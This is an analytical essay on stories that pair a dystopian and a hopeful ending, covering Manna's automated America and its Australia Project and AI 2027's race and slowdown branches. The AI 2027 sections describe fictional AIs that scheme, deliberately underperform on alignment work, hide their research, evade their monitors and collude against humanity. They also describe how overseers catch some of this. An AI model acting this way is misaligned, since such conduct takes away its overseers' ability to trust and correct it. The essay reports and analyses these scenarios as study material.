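# Paired dystopian and hopeful endings in stories of the transition to advanced AI

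## What a paired ending is

A paired ending is a storytelling device in which one work presents two outcomes, one bad and one good, that develop from much the same starting point. Writers have used it for stories about the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2003, when Marshall Brain published his short novel *Manna*. In Brain's America, restaurants and shops install software that directs their staff through headsets, robots later take over the work, and the government moves the unemployed into windowless dormitories. The book also describes the Australia Project, where people jointly own the resources behind the robots and work only if they want to.

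*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) builds its pair differently, by branching one story into two endings. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, until October 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and in 2030 AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee holds back, the company rebuilds its AI more carefully, and people go on to settle the solar system.

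In a story with paired endings, the shared opening is whatever comes before the outcomes separate. The fork is the event or choice at which they separate, and a branch is one of the continuations after it. The hopeful branch is the continuation that the author presents as better, though not necessarily as ideal. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice at their fork, but they reject many of the things people do afterwards in the slowdown ending.

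Two technical terms are also common in the newer works. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Misaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. In *AI 2027*, the developers write down their intentions in a document called the Spec and train the AI on it, but they have no way to check whether the training worked. Two of their models are misaligned. One is honest only where someone can verify its claims, but it doesn't scheme. Its successor understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them. Neither superintelligence nor misalignment explains much of the misery in Brain's America, where the software does what the restaurant chain paid for.

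### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

These works mix several kinds of statement, and some of the disagreement about them comes from mistaking one kind for another. Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding. "There is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday" is a forecast, a claim about what will probably happen, ideally with a probability. "Hire a tent" is a recommendation, a claim about what they should do, and it can be good advice even if everyone knows they will ignore it. A scenario is a detailed story of one way the day could go: the rain starts at two, the caterer's van gets stuck in the field, and the guests miss their meal. The scenario is useful if it prompts the couple to inspect the field, even if nobody thinks it is the most likely outcome.

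That story also contains a conditional claim, the sort of statement that matters most for paired endings. A conditional claim has the form "if A happens, B follows". "If it rains, the van will sink into the field" can be true even if Saturday is dry. To check it, you would look at the soil, not the weather forecast.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of adopting some plan, and the plan has an 80% chance of working if they do. A story in which they adopt the plan and it works has a 4% chance of coming true (0.05 × 0.80), so it is a very poor forecast. But a voter deciding whether to support the plan should care about the 80%, and how it compares with the chances under other plans.

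Adding detail also makes a story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 35% chance of happening. At 80% a step, the chance drops to about 11%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so its authors could hardly expect all of it to happen, and they describe it as one of many possible futures. According to the introduction to the PDF edition, they repeatedly asked what would happen next, wrote that down, and later threw the draft away and started again.

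In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 saying that the year in its title had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work), and that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true. If the chances peak in 2027 and then trail off over many later years, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived falls after 2027.

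Other organisations use scenarios to explore a range of futures rather than to give a best guess. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five, from a new slump in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. CFG chose them for variety as well as plausibility, so that policymakers can test a policy against them. A paired ending leaves out most of that range to draw a sharp contrast between two outcomes.

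### Three ways to arrange the pair

*Manna* puts two societies side by side. They exist in the same years and have much the same machines but different rules, above all about ownership. The narrator, Jacob Lewis, can compare them because he lives in one and is then invited to the other. In Brain's fifth chapter, two women sit in his dormitory room and hand him a thick Australia Project catalogue. Reading the story is a bit like comparing two countries, and it does not need a moment at which one society could have gone either way.

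Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, nonetheless presents the book as being about a choice. On the contents page, he asks what will happen to people once robots have eliminated half the jobs, promises one outcome full of hope and one full of misery, and asks which one society will follow. Karl Widerquist, who reviewed the 2012 Kindle edition, called the novel essentially a thought experiment about two ways society might react to the same technology. He also read it as an argument for basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and thought the warning in the American half mattered most to that cause.

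A small change in the text fits the reading of the story as a thought experiment. A reader who started the forum thread *robotic doom?* (2003) on 31 August that year quoted the story's opening, in which the first restaurant switches on its software on May 17, 2010. The chapter on Brain's site now gives the day but no year. With the year, a reader could at least have checked the sentence against what happened on that date. Without it, nearly all the story's claims are conditional: if machines do most of the work and a few people own them, this is how everyone else will live.

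*AI 2027* tells a single story, with one set of people, one AI and one rivalry with China, until a committee vote splits it into two endings. The vote is 6–4 in both, but the winning side differs, so two members changing their votes would be enough to switch the ending. The work was published on 3 April 2025. Its five credited authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the material to make it readable; Thomas Larsen; Eli Lifland; and Romeo Dean. They say that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy.

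That goal applies to the two endings in different ways. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and, by their own account, wrote what they thought would most likely lead to humans staying in control instead. So the race ending describes what they expected to happen next, while the slowdown ending describes how people would probably keep control from that point, supposing they do. The authors call the slowdown ending a forecast, which is fair as long as readers remember that the outcome was chosen before the route to it. Pairing the endings does not mean that the authors find them equally likely.

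In July 2026 the same group, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, took a different approach with *AI 2040*, whose full title adds "Plan A". It sets a recommended path beside rejected ones, so the group's preference is clear from the start. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Plan A is an international deal under which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Plans B, C, D and S are the other main ways the United States could respond or fail to respond. The group's announcement explains that "Plan A" is what they think should happen, and that they chose "2040" because, in this story, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

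Whether an ending counts as hopeful depends a good deal on the endings it is compared with. In 2025, *AI 2027* offered its slowdown ending as "a more hopeful way things could end". *AI 2040*, by the same authors, opens by summing up *AI 2027* as a prediction of either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The second outcome can only be the slowdown ending, in which a small committee controls the AIs.

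*AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors recommend that governments carry out the plan, though they do not expect them to, and predict what would follow if they did. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America makes only good choices in the story because the authors decided it would, while every other country has to behave believably and will try to thwart America when it has reason to. An American president's offer of a deal to China is therefore an assumption, but China's acceptance is a prediction, so a critic who thinks China would refuse has found a real fault.

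This asks a lot of readers, who have to keep track of which sentences the authors would defend as likely. One of the complaints Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that the scenario mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. The complaint has some merit, because although the authors state the division at the start, a story told year by year cannot keep repeating it. Kokotajlo defends the story form as a test. On a Lawfare podcast, after the host Kevin Frazier teased him about getting to assume that a policy comes to fruition, he said that many ambitious plans for AI fall apart once someone works through what carrying them out would involve. The group calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny". To the objection that nobody will adopt the plan, Kokotajlo replied in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good to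 people who will probably not listen, which is a sound defence of a recommendation but not of a forecast.

### Two questions about the device

When a story splits at a vote and one side ends in extinction, most readers will conclude that the vote made the difference. They have read two conditional claims, one about what follows if the committee goes on and one about what follows if it slows down. The pair supports that conclusion only if every other difference between the two sides results from the vote. An author can unintentionally break this rule by giving one side better luck or an easier engineering problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their endings start from "roughly the same premises", so the comparison depends heavily on how similar those premises are. In *Manna*, the corresponding question is whether the ownership rules explain the whole difference between the dormitories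 and Australia, or whether Brain has also given the Australians better neighbours.

The other question is whether the hopeful branch is sketchier than the dystopian one. A branch can be sketchy in four ways. The easiest to measure is its length in words. A branch can also have too few causal steps explaining how one state of affairs leads to the next. Brain's second chapter has plenty of these steps. Employers' systems exchange records on every worker, so a worker fired from one shop cannot find a job at another. As a result, nobody can bargain, and pay sinks to the legal minimum. A reader can dispute any of these steps, which would be impossible if Brain had written only that wages fell.

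The fourth chapter of Brain's *Manna* describes daily life in detail, including the size of a dormitory room (five feet by ten), the colour of everything in the building (brown) and the length of the walk to the toilets (about 200 feet). A story can supply all this without explaining who holds power, that is, who gives the machines their orders and who could stop them. Widerquist complained of a similar omission in the book's Australian half, which passes over the fear that someone might misuse the central computer system, although people hand it a great deal of control over their lives and even their bodies.

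A branch can be thick in one of these ways and thin in the others, so we can't answer the question by counting words. *AI 2040* makes the question even harder because it is a hopeful story that runs year by year to 2040 and comes with more than a dozen supplements.

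## Manna's America and its Australia Project

In Brain's America, the unemployed end up in dormitories that nobody originally set out to build. A restaurant chain wants cleaner toilets, its competitors want to keep up, and some years later a government wants a smaller welfare bill. Each uses the machines available at the time to get what it wants. Brain gives the first four of his eight chapters to this decline and the other four to Jacob's departure for Australia and his life there.

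### From the headset to the dormitory

In the first chapter of Brain's book, Jacob is a teenager working at Burger-G, a fictional chain. Some of its restaurants are clean and polite, others are chaotic, and one bad visit can put a customer off the whole chain. The company therefore pays a consultant for software to replace the managers. The software, called Manna, gives the book its title and runs on a PC at the back of a restaurant in Cary, North Carolina. It uses customer numbers from the cash registers to predict when the bins will fill up, and customers can press help buttons to report problems. Manna cuts each job into small steps and speaks them one at a time into a worker's headset. The worker says "OK" and hears the next step. When Jane has cleaned the restroom, Manna may send Lisa to inspect it.

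Jacob, who is fifteen, doesn't mind. The work gets easier, the voice never shouts, and it will play music. His father, an airline pilot, tells him he is "nothing but a piece of a robot". After three months of fixes, worker performance has nearly doubled, so Burger-G installs Manna nationwide, cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, and saves nearly $100 million a year. Tighter staffing saves another $150 million. The other chains then have to install something similar to compete.

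In Brain's second chapter, later versions of Manna take over more of the managers' work. Version 2.0 connects to the telephone network and email, so it can remind people of their shifts and call in replacements. Version 3.0 can fire workers. When Steven Canis arrives late for the third time, he works normally for half an hour before Manna tells him to walk to the back of the store. A security guard is waiting there with three sheets of paper, and Manna reads him the terms of his dismissal. Word gets around and people stop being late, which gives employers a reason to keep the feature.

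Manna version 4.0 times each task. A worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds is told that the industry average is 3 minutes 30 seconds, and anyone who consistently lags is fired. If employers keep firing their slowest workers, the average presumably keeps getting faster, though Brain doesn't say this.

Once employers share their records on every worker, Manna's polite requests become hard to refuse. The software phones workers to ask whether they can arrive in under ten minutes to help with a rush of customers. Anyone who refuses too often loses the job and the chance of another, so printed schedules no longer mean much.

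Jacob's friend Brian works in a huge discount store and can go a whole shift without seeing a colleague, because Manna routes the staff around each other and staggers their breaks. Brian guesses that the aim is to stop them wasting time chatting. Keeping them apart would also make a union very hard to organise. Manna eventually manages about half the workers in the United States.

Robots come next, once engineers give them eyesight. In Brain's third chapter, a university team links 1,000 video game consoles into a $500,000 machine that can interpret what it sees, and a chip company later sells a vision module for $8,000. *Robotic Freedom*, an essay by Brain from the same period, gives the federal minimum wage as $5.15 an hour, which comes to about $10,700 a year for a full-time worker. The module is only one part of a robot, but the employer doesn't have to buy it again every year. Within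 two years, Burger-G is testing a restaurant with no staff at the original site in Cary, where Manna now instructs robots instead of people. The switch is easier because the company had already broken every job into steps that need little judgement when workers took their instructions through headsets.

A reader who reviewed Brain on Goodreads in 2015 objected that employers would not leave so many people idle. Mass layoffs would make labour cheap, so someone would find a use for it, and wages would go further because robots would make goods cheaper. Brain had already answered part of this in *Robotic Nation FAQ*, arguing that cheaper bread does not help someone with no money and that robots, not people, will build and repair the robots. A legal minimum wage also stops employers from offering the very low pay that the reviewer's argument requires.

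But the objection does point to a gap, because the novel doesn't explain who buys the burgers. People in the dormitories have no income, and Brain writes in the FAQ that capitalism does not work unless consumers have money to spend. In the novel, Linda, one of the two Australian visitors, says only that the American economy shrank. Firms could still plausibly bring this about without meaning to, because each one saves money by replacing its own staff and is harmed only when the others do the same.

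The government first sends welfare cheques, then finds that it can house and feed people directly for less. Robots can put up a dormitory in a week from what Brain calls terrafoam, a foamed clay that they fire like brick. Each building originally held 76,800 people, and the government is doubling that with bunk beds. By this time only candidates backed by the rich can get on the ballot, so politicians have no reason to spend more. Linda explains that residents are kept inside because they would be homeless if they walked away, and the wealthy do not want to look at homeless people.

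Jacob, who becomes a teacher and then an administrator, stays employed longer than most. His dismissal shows how the parts of the system work together. Manna tells him on a Friday afternoon that he has lost his job. It already knows that he can't pay his next rent, that nobody is hiring and that no friend has offered him a room. Two robots walk him out of the building, ask him three questions they already know the answers to, and direct him onto a bus. At the dormitory he may take walks, but at a certain distance robots turn him back with an excuse, such as construction work, a flash flood or a rabid dog. He has twice refused to turn back, and both times he woke up in his room after an injection.

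### Talking headsets in 2026

Software now does some of this in real burger restaurants. In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets with an AI voice, "Patty", in 500 American restaurants, according to Fortune's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026). The voice tells the manager when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke or when a customer has used a QR code to report a messy bathroom. Manna's help buttons served the same purpose. Employees can also ask it how to make a menu item. Inc.'s *Burger King's new AI assistant is designed to be helpful* adds that the system can suggest shift replacements, guide food preparation and nudge staff towards sales goals. These functions cover much of version 1.0 in Brain's numbering and a little of version 2.0.

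Burger King's assistant, Patty, does less than version 3.0 of Manna. It listens for words such as "please" and "thank you" and contributes to a friendliness rating. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to the company, this rating is for the restaurant and the system does not score individual workers. Burger King describes the feature as a coaching aid and planned to put the assistant in 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of 2026. Patty helps a human manager, while Manna replaces the manager and fires the staff. Much of that difference depends on company policy, though, because a system that listens through employees' headsets could probably rate each employee if the company wanted it to.

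### What a share in Australia buys

Eric Renson, who founds the Australia Project, is an American from the open software movement. He sees Manna in its early years, tries to fight it, decides that he can't win, and starts a corporation instead. The corporation is called 4GC, Inc., short for "fourth generation civilization", the earlier generations being hunting and gathering, farming, and industry. In Brain's fifth chapter, it sells one billion shares at $1,000 each to one billion people, raising $1 trillion. It pays $250 billion for 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback, then buys mines, factories and companies around the world. It also builds automated factories that make robots. Later the citizens of Australia choose to merge the rest of the continent into the Project.

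Linda says it took about $600 billion to make a billion people self-sufficient, a startlingly low $600 each for a lifetime of housing, food and clothes. Brain justifies the figure by arguing that robots can make more robots, so people who own land, an energy supply and the first set of machines need not pay anyone for what comes afterwards. Nearly the whole economy of the Australian half depends on this argument.

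Another Goodreads reader, David, doubted that the fundraising would work. He wrote that investing every penny might be an obvious choice once the society existed, but that far fewer people would do it in advance. A billion buyers is a lot to ask, since that was about one in six of the people alive when Brain was writing.

Robotic Future News' *The Australia Project* (2006) preserves an older version of Linda's speech, in which the Project began in 2012. That was two years after Brain's original date for the first headset, and well before robots replaced the workers. Brain's chapter no longer gives a year, but Renson still acts on a vision of "the coming robots". People could therefore buy shares while they still earned wages.

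Jacob's father bought two shares in the Australia Project. Jacob learns of them only when Linda and her companion Cynthia come to his room after his first year in the dormitory, and Brain never explains why nobody came sooner. Since each person can use only one share, Jacob gives the other to his roommate, Burt. The two men sign a sheet of principles and leave that day. The robots don't object, because they will have two fewer people to feed.

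The Australia Project has nine principles, each three words long. Signatories commit to equality and total recycling, give up anonymity and private ownership, and promise to tell the truth, do no harm and obey the rules. The last two principles are "Live your life", which Linda explains as the freedom to design one's own life, and "Better and better", a promise of constant innovation.

The corporation owns the land, the factories and the robots, and the citizens own the corporation in equal shares, so "Nothing is owned" is slightly misleading. They have given up the chance to own more of it than anyone else. People keep their clothes and furniture until they die or hand them back for recycling.

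Every citizen receives 1,000 credits a week, whether or not they do anything useful. Housing costs 100 to 500 credits a week, and Cynthia's outfit costs six. The credits track how much each person takes from a limited supply of energy and other resources, and aren't payment for work. Citizens can also pool them. In Brain's sixth chapter, millions of people who want to visit an orbiting hotel pledge credits in advance, and the robots set aside resources to design and then build space elevators. Engineers join in because they like the project.

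Anyone can add a clothing design to the catalogue, and if only three people want it, the robots make three. Brain is persuasive here that profit rules out such small runs, since a company normally drops a product when sales to a handful of people would not cover staff, advertising and rent.

### The implant and its referees

On the third day of Jacob's six-week orientation, Linda tells him about Vertebrane, a computer that robot surgeons install in the neck. The surgeons replace three vertebrae and route the nerves for the senses and muscles through the new ones. A person with the implant can make phone calls by thinking, see arrows on the walls that point the way to a plane, or enter a virtual world that feels real. Vertebrane can also put the body through an hour of hard exercise while its owner watches a film and feels nothing. Jacob asks some sensible questions and has the operation the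 same day. He used to love computer games, and the thought of an immersive one persuades him.

The same connection lets the authorities enforce the rules from inside people's bodies. Robot referees, or "refs", monitor what everyone is sensing and doing. If someone runs at another person with a raised bat, a ref disconnects the attacker's brain from his muscles and takes control of his body. The Project then detains him, reviews what happened and retrains him. It also detains people for screaming obscenities in public.

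The Project logs every walk from a home to a park. Residents can look up who passed their house, and the system logs that search as well, so the walker can find out who looked. Cynthia says there has not been a murder in years and that everyone knows what happens to murderers, but neither she nor Linda tells Jacob what that is.

About 69% of the book's 1,688 ratings on Brain's Goodreads page are four or five stars, and one reader, Patrick, called the ending perhaps the happiest imaginable. But because of the implant, many readers dislike the society that Brain wants them to admire. One wrote in 2013 that they had expected a punch line that never came. Another complained in 2022 that Jacob learns robots can take over his body, finds it wonderful and moves on. Warren Fournier wrote in a 2023 review that both societies subject people to elite forces and that neither could last. Deane Barker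 found the first three chapters quite interesting but objected to "downright creepy ideas" presented as obviously desirable.

Brain anticipated some of this. When Jacob feels a chill at the mention of voices in the head, Linda tells him firmly that Vertebrane is nothing like Manna. She says Manna orders people to scrub toilets and shocks them through a collar if they are slow, whereas people with Vertebrane are always in control of it. Jacob's own account of America never mentions a collar. Her distinction holds for films, phone calls and directions, which people ask for, but not for the refs, who take over a body without permission. Linda describes the refs to Jacob a few minutes after this reassurance.

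The other worry is that somebody could seize the whole system. Jacob raises it in the last chapter, when he asks what would stop someone from turning everyone into an army of zombies, although Widerquist thought that the book ignored the danger of misuse. Linda replies that nobody can upload a program into a human brain, because people learn through their eyes and ears and can reject what they take in. Vertebrane and the robots, she says, also learn instead of running programs, and they have a stricter moral code than most people do. If someone tried to teach them something monstrous, they would refuse. She admits that the early machines executed code blindly, but says that the Project soon moved beyond them.

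This is a fairly good answer about hackers, for a novel. But people do pick up terrible ideas through their eyes and ears, sometimes millions of them, so the comparison is less comforting than Linda thinks. Her answer also leaves out the people who are entitled to run the system. Brain doesn't say whether the refs would enforce a cruel rule adopted by a majority of citizens or refuse because of their moral code. If they refused, the machines would have the final say over the citizens.

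Linda says only that everyone helps make the rules and that almost a week of orientation covers the subject. One reader on The StoryGraph, a book site, asked how a community would agree on rules for such an "extremely authoritarian" central system, and what would happen if other countries attacked the Project to get its technology.

Jacob's consent is also weaker than it looks. He promises to obey the rules before anyone has taught him what they are, while still in a building he has spent a year trying to leave. Another Goodreads reader, Rocio, asked what happens to people who refuse the implant. Living without it would be awkward at least, since residents order everything through it.

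Jacob ends up in a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he makes clay pots and often leaves Vertebrane in the background for days at a time. Burt lives almost entirely in virtual worlds, and his new community is looking forward to racks that will keep a person's brain alive without the body. Brain offers the two men's very different choices as evidence of freedom, though both still have the implant.

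### Similar machines, different owners

Jacob falls asleep on a plane in America and wakes up above Australia. Both countries have robots that cook, clean, build and keep order, but Australia is ahead by the time he arrives. Its space elevators are already running, while in America he had last heard that they were fifty years away. Linda attributes the difference to the shrunken American economy and to rich people who would rather sue each other than cooperate. Brain thus treats Australia's technical lead as a result of its rules, not luck.

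Besides its ownership rules, Australia has the advantage of some control over who joins. The founding shareholders were people willing to bet $1,000 on an equal society. Newcomers sign the principles, and the Project gives them six weeks of training so that they won't upset the balance. If someone still doesn't fit in, it trains them again. Some of the harmony in the Australian half may come from this selection and training, and an America that changed only its ownership rules would not automatically get that part. But Burt got in because he happened to share Jacob's room, and he seems to do fine.

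Both societies have surveillance, so it can't explain the contrast between them. In America, cameras and microphones cover nearly every public space, and robots stop a wandering resident with an injection. In Australia, the refs stop an attacker by disabling his muscles, which is not so different for the person being stopped. The systems differ in whom the machines serve and what they tell people. American robots protect the comfort of a few owners and make up stories about rabid dogs. Australian refs enforce rules that the citizens are supposed to have made, and afterwards they explain the rule and take questions. For Brain, these differences are enough to make one system a prison and the other a free country. Marie-Paule, another of Brain's readers on Goodreads, noticed that both visions make robotic control of human behaviour central to security, and wished for a third somewhere between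 them.

### Americans without a share

By the time Jacob reaches the dormitory, its residents can do almost nothing to change America. The authorities label people terrorists for even discussing a protest and jail them before it starts. Robots guard the rich, and elections are for show. When Jacob repeats that there has to be a way out, Burt laughs and says, "You can't redesign society. No one can." Jacob replies that society needs redesigning but admits he has no idea how to do it. Brain gives neither man a better answer before the women arrive with their catalogues.

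People had more options earlier. A share cost about five weeks' full-time pay at the old minimum wage of $5.15 an hour, a lot for a poor family but not impossible. But there were only a billion shares for the whole world, and buyers had to trust a stranger's plan for a country that did not exist yet. Workers could also have organised, or voted for someone who would tax the owners of the robots, but Brain shows nobody trying. He ends the third chapter by asking what would happen to the half of the population about to lose its service jobs, and opens the fourth with Jacob and Burt going for a walk outside a terrafoam building. He skips the years in between, when Americans might have chosen differently.

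Australia does change, when its citizens choose to merge with the Project. They have a working example nearby and, apparently, a government that still does what they ask. Brain covers this in a couple of sentences, though it is the only time in the book that an existing country switches from one system to the other. David, the Goodreads reader who doubted the fundraising, also doubted that the old Australian government would have let it happen, given how much power the wealthy were gaining from automation elsewhere.

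In the story, then, individual Americans can escape, but the country as a whole has no way out. About 400,000 people arrive in Australia every day, and at that rate the Project could take in a billion people in under seven years. But Jacob gets out because his father bought a share, and Burt because Jacob's father bought a spare, while the man two doors down is offered nothing.

This is hard to reconcile with a speech Burt makes on their walk. He asks what Jacob did for the world's poor when his family had a swimming pool, and answers for him that he did nothing because he couldn't see them. In Australia both men are living in luxury, on the far side of the world from the dormitories, and neither asks what could be done for the people still inside.

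Outside the novel, Brain proposed that the United States pay every citizen $25,000 a year from a central account, so that losing a job to a robot would not be a catastrophe. He listed about sixteen ways to fund the account, from advertisements on the backs of dollar bills to heavy taxes on very high incomes, though he said he didn't necessarily agree with them all. One was a national mutual fund that would hold perhaps 20% of the shares in every corporation on behalf of all citizens, which is the closest he came to proposing 4GC for America. But Brain insisted that he was a capitalist and that the plan had nothing to do with collective ownership. Citizens would keep their businesses and earn whatever they could on top of the stipend. The Australia Project therefore goes much further than what Brain recommended for the United States.

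Widerquist read the novel as a case for basic income, and the stipend is the part of Brain's thinking that fits this reading. The weekly credits in Australia are close to a basic income because they are regular, equal and carry no duty to work. Widerquist noted, however, that the story soon moves past basic income to a society with no need for paid labour. Machines were already replacing human effort, he wrote, and he concluded that basic income has to be part of the answer if the economy no longer needs everyone to work. Brain (2014) later argued for the policy by name in *Basic Income*.

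The obvious difficulty is money. Paying $25,000 to nearly 300 million people would have cost about $7.5 trillion a year, when the American economy produced roughly $10 trillion. Brain replied that the payments would start at $500 per person and grow over one or two decades, and that the extra spending would help the economy double. He also pointed out that the federal government was already collecting and spending about $7,000 per person, but that was less than a third of the target and was already being used for other things.

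His more entertaining ideas would not raise enough money. He estimated that the advertisements on banknotes would bring in about $25 per person per year. Alaska's oil fund, his best working example, paid each resident $1,500 in 2002. Most of the money would have to come from large taxes or a large stake in the country's companies. Congress would have to take either one from the wealthy people who, by the novel's fourth chapter, decide who can run for Congress.

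## AI 2027's race and slowdown endings

Unlike *Manna*, *AI 2027* shows the moment of choice, a single committee meeting in October 2027. Its opening chapters explain why the meeting takes place and why both sides have a case.

### How the committee comes to vote

OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, because each one helps build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a research multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, the company improves its algorithms ten times as fast as it would without AI help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. By then 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing the research, and the human staff can barely follow it. Ordinary life has changed much less. By October AIs do a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment is still within its historic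 range.

DeepCent, China's leading AI company in the story, has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Chinese spies stole an earlier model, Agent-2, in February 2027, and DeepCent is now two months behind. Because each week brings a year of progress, two months is a large lead, and the American government is terrified of losing it.

In the shared opening, the models of 2025 reason by writing notes to themselves in English, called a chain of thought, which researchers can read. In March 2027, OpenBrain switches to "neuralese", in which a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself. The lists can carry over a thousand times more information than words, but people can't read them. Agent-4 thinks in neuralese, and even its overseer, the older Agent-3, can't follow it. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest, so it ends up caring about research and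 influence and treating the Spec as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

OpenBrain partly catches Agent-4's scheming. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks (alignment is the job of giving an AI the goals its developers intend). This suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms, so none of this is proof. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, so both endings already depend on some luck.

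The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and use Agent-3 to design something more transparent. Someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project now relies on an AI that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes extra training and monitoring for Agent-4 so that the project can continue at almost full speed.

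### The race ending

In AI 2027's race ending, six members of the Oversight Committee vote to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then has its own alignment problem, because it has to make Agent-5 share its goals. It has 300,000 copies working on this at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human specialists. It gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

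In the race ending, Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain in November 2027. It is better at office politics than any group of people, and it knows what evidence would make the committee stop, so it makes sure none appears. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own safety experts' findings, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he nods. AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

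For two years after that, life is wonderful. Agent-5 advises officials and generals, and in 2028 OpenBrain releases it to the public. It also convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the usual regulations don't apply and AIs direct people building robot factories. The workers get detailed orders through phones and augmented reality glasses, much as they do in Brain's story, but with enormous salaries.

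By 2029 America and China have both built many new weapons, and their AIs help negotiate a peace. Each side agrees to replace its AI with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish but actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. Poverty ends, most diseases become curable, and people grow more confident as weeks pass without treachery. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills them all. Its robots spread through the solar system. On Earth, bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves sit in office-like settings and approve of everything they see.

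### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, six members vote to slow down. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to exchange thoughts. The copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack, and many have to keep up old lies. Researchers use weaker models to find these lies, then use the lies to train a lie detector.

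OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times the expertise. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same questions about its research. Every version claims that the work is too complicated for humans, but when the researchers keep asking for details, the versions give conflicting answers. It turns out that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inner workings of neural networks and has hidden this so that it could shape its successor. OpenBrain finally shuts it down.

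The replacement, Safer-1, has to think in English, so it multiplies the speed of research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same, but researchers would notice any serious plotting by reading its chain of thought. They try many training methods and check the thoughts each one produces against the Spec. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and has a readable chain of thought. Safer-2 helps to develop and oversee Safer-3, whose thoughts people can no longer read directly, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4. In April 2028 Safer-4 is superintelligent. AIs wrote most of the case for trusting it, and some of the alignment team beg for more time. OpenBrain continues anyway, because DeepCent is close behind.

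OpenBrain's lead shrinks while it rebuilds its AI. To protect that lead, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, in November 2027. The government closes the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rival companies' leaders agree because they get places in the merged project. DeepCent still catches up in December, but OpenBrain's much greater computing power puts it ahead again by February 2028.

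The Oversight Committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Only the full committee can approve changes to the Spec. Members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard to use a superintelligence to plot against another member.

In the slowdown ending, China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a joint research project and an international inspectorate but take no action. In February 2028, the American AI Safer-3 tells the President he can hold back, race hard or make a deal. He chooses to race, and both countries then start building robots and weapons, much as they do in the race ending.

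In July, DeepCent-2, the latest Chinese model, secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks for terms. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to the strength of their sides, so Safer-4 gets most of them. They write a decoy treaty for the public and agree to build Consensus-1, an AI that will enforce the real terms and run on chips that can run nothing else. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the decoy. The treaty is hugely popular. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, easily wins the presidential election in November.

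In 2029 people have robots, fusion power and cures for many diseases, and basic income and foreign aid end poverty. Wealth inequality rises steeply, but even the richest tycoon ranks below the few people who control the AIs. A superintelligent surveillance system mostly targets real crime. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have been planning for years, and democratic elections follow. Countries join a world government that is branded as the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States, and people set off to settle the solar system.

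### What has to go right after the vote

The vote alone does not produce this ending. At least nine other things have to go right in the months that follow:

1. Agent-4 has to stay in its datacentres and let people investigate it, although it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and can tell that they suspect it.
2. The isolated copies have to contradict each other, and the new lie detector has to be good enough to show it. Companies had ignored earlier detectors because they gave so many false alarms.
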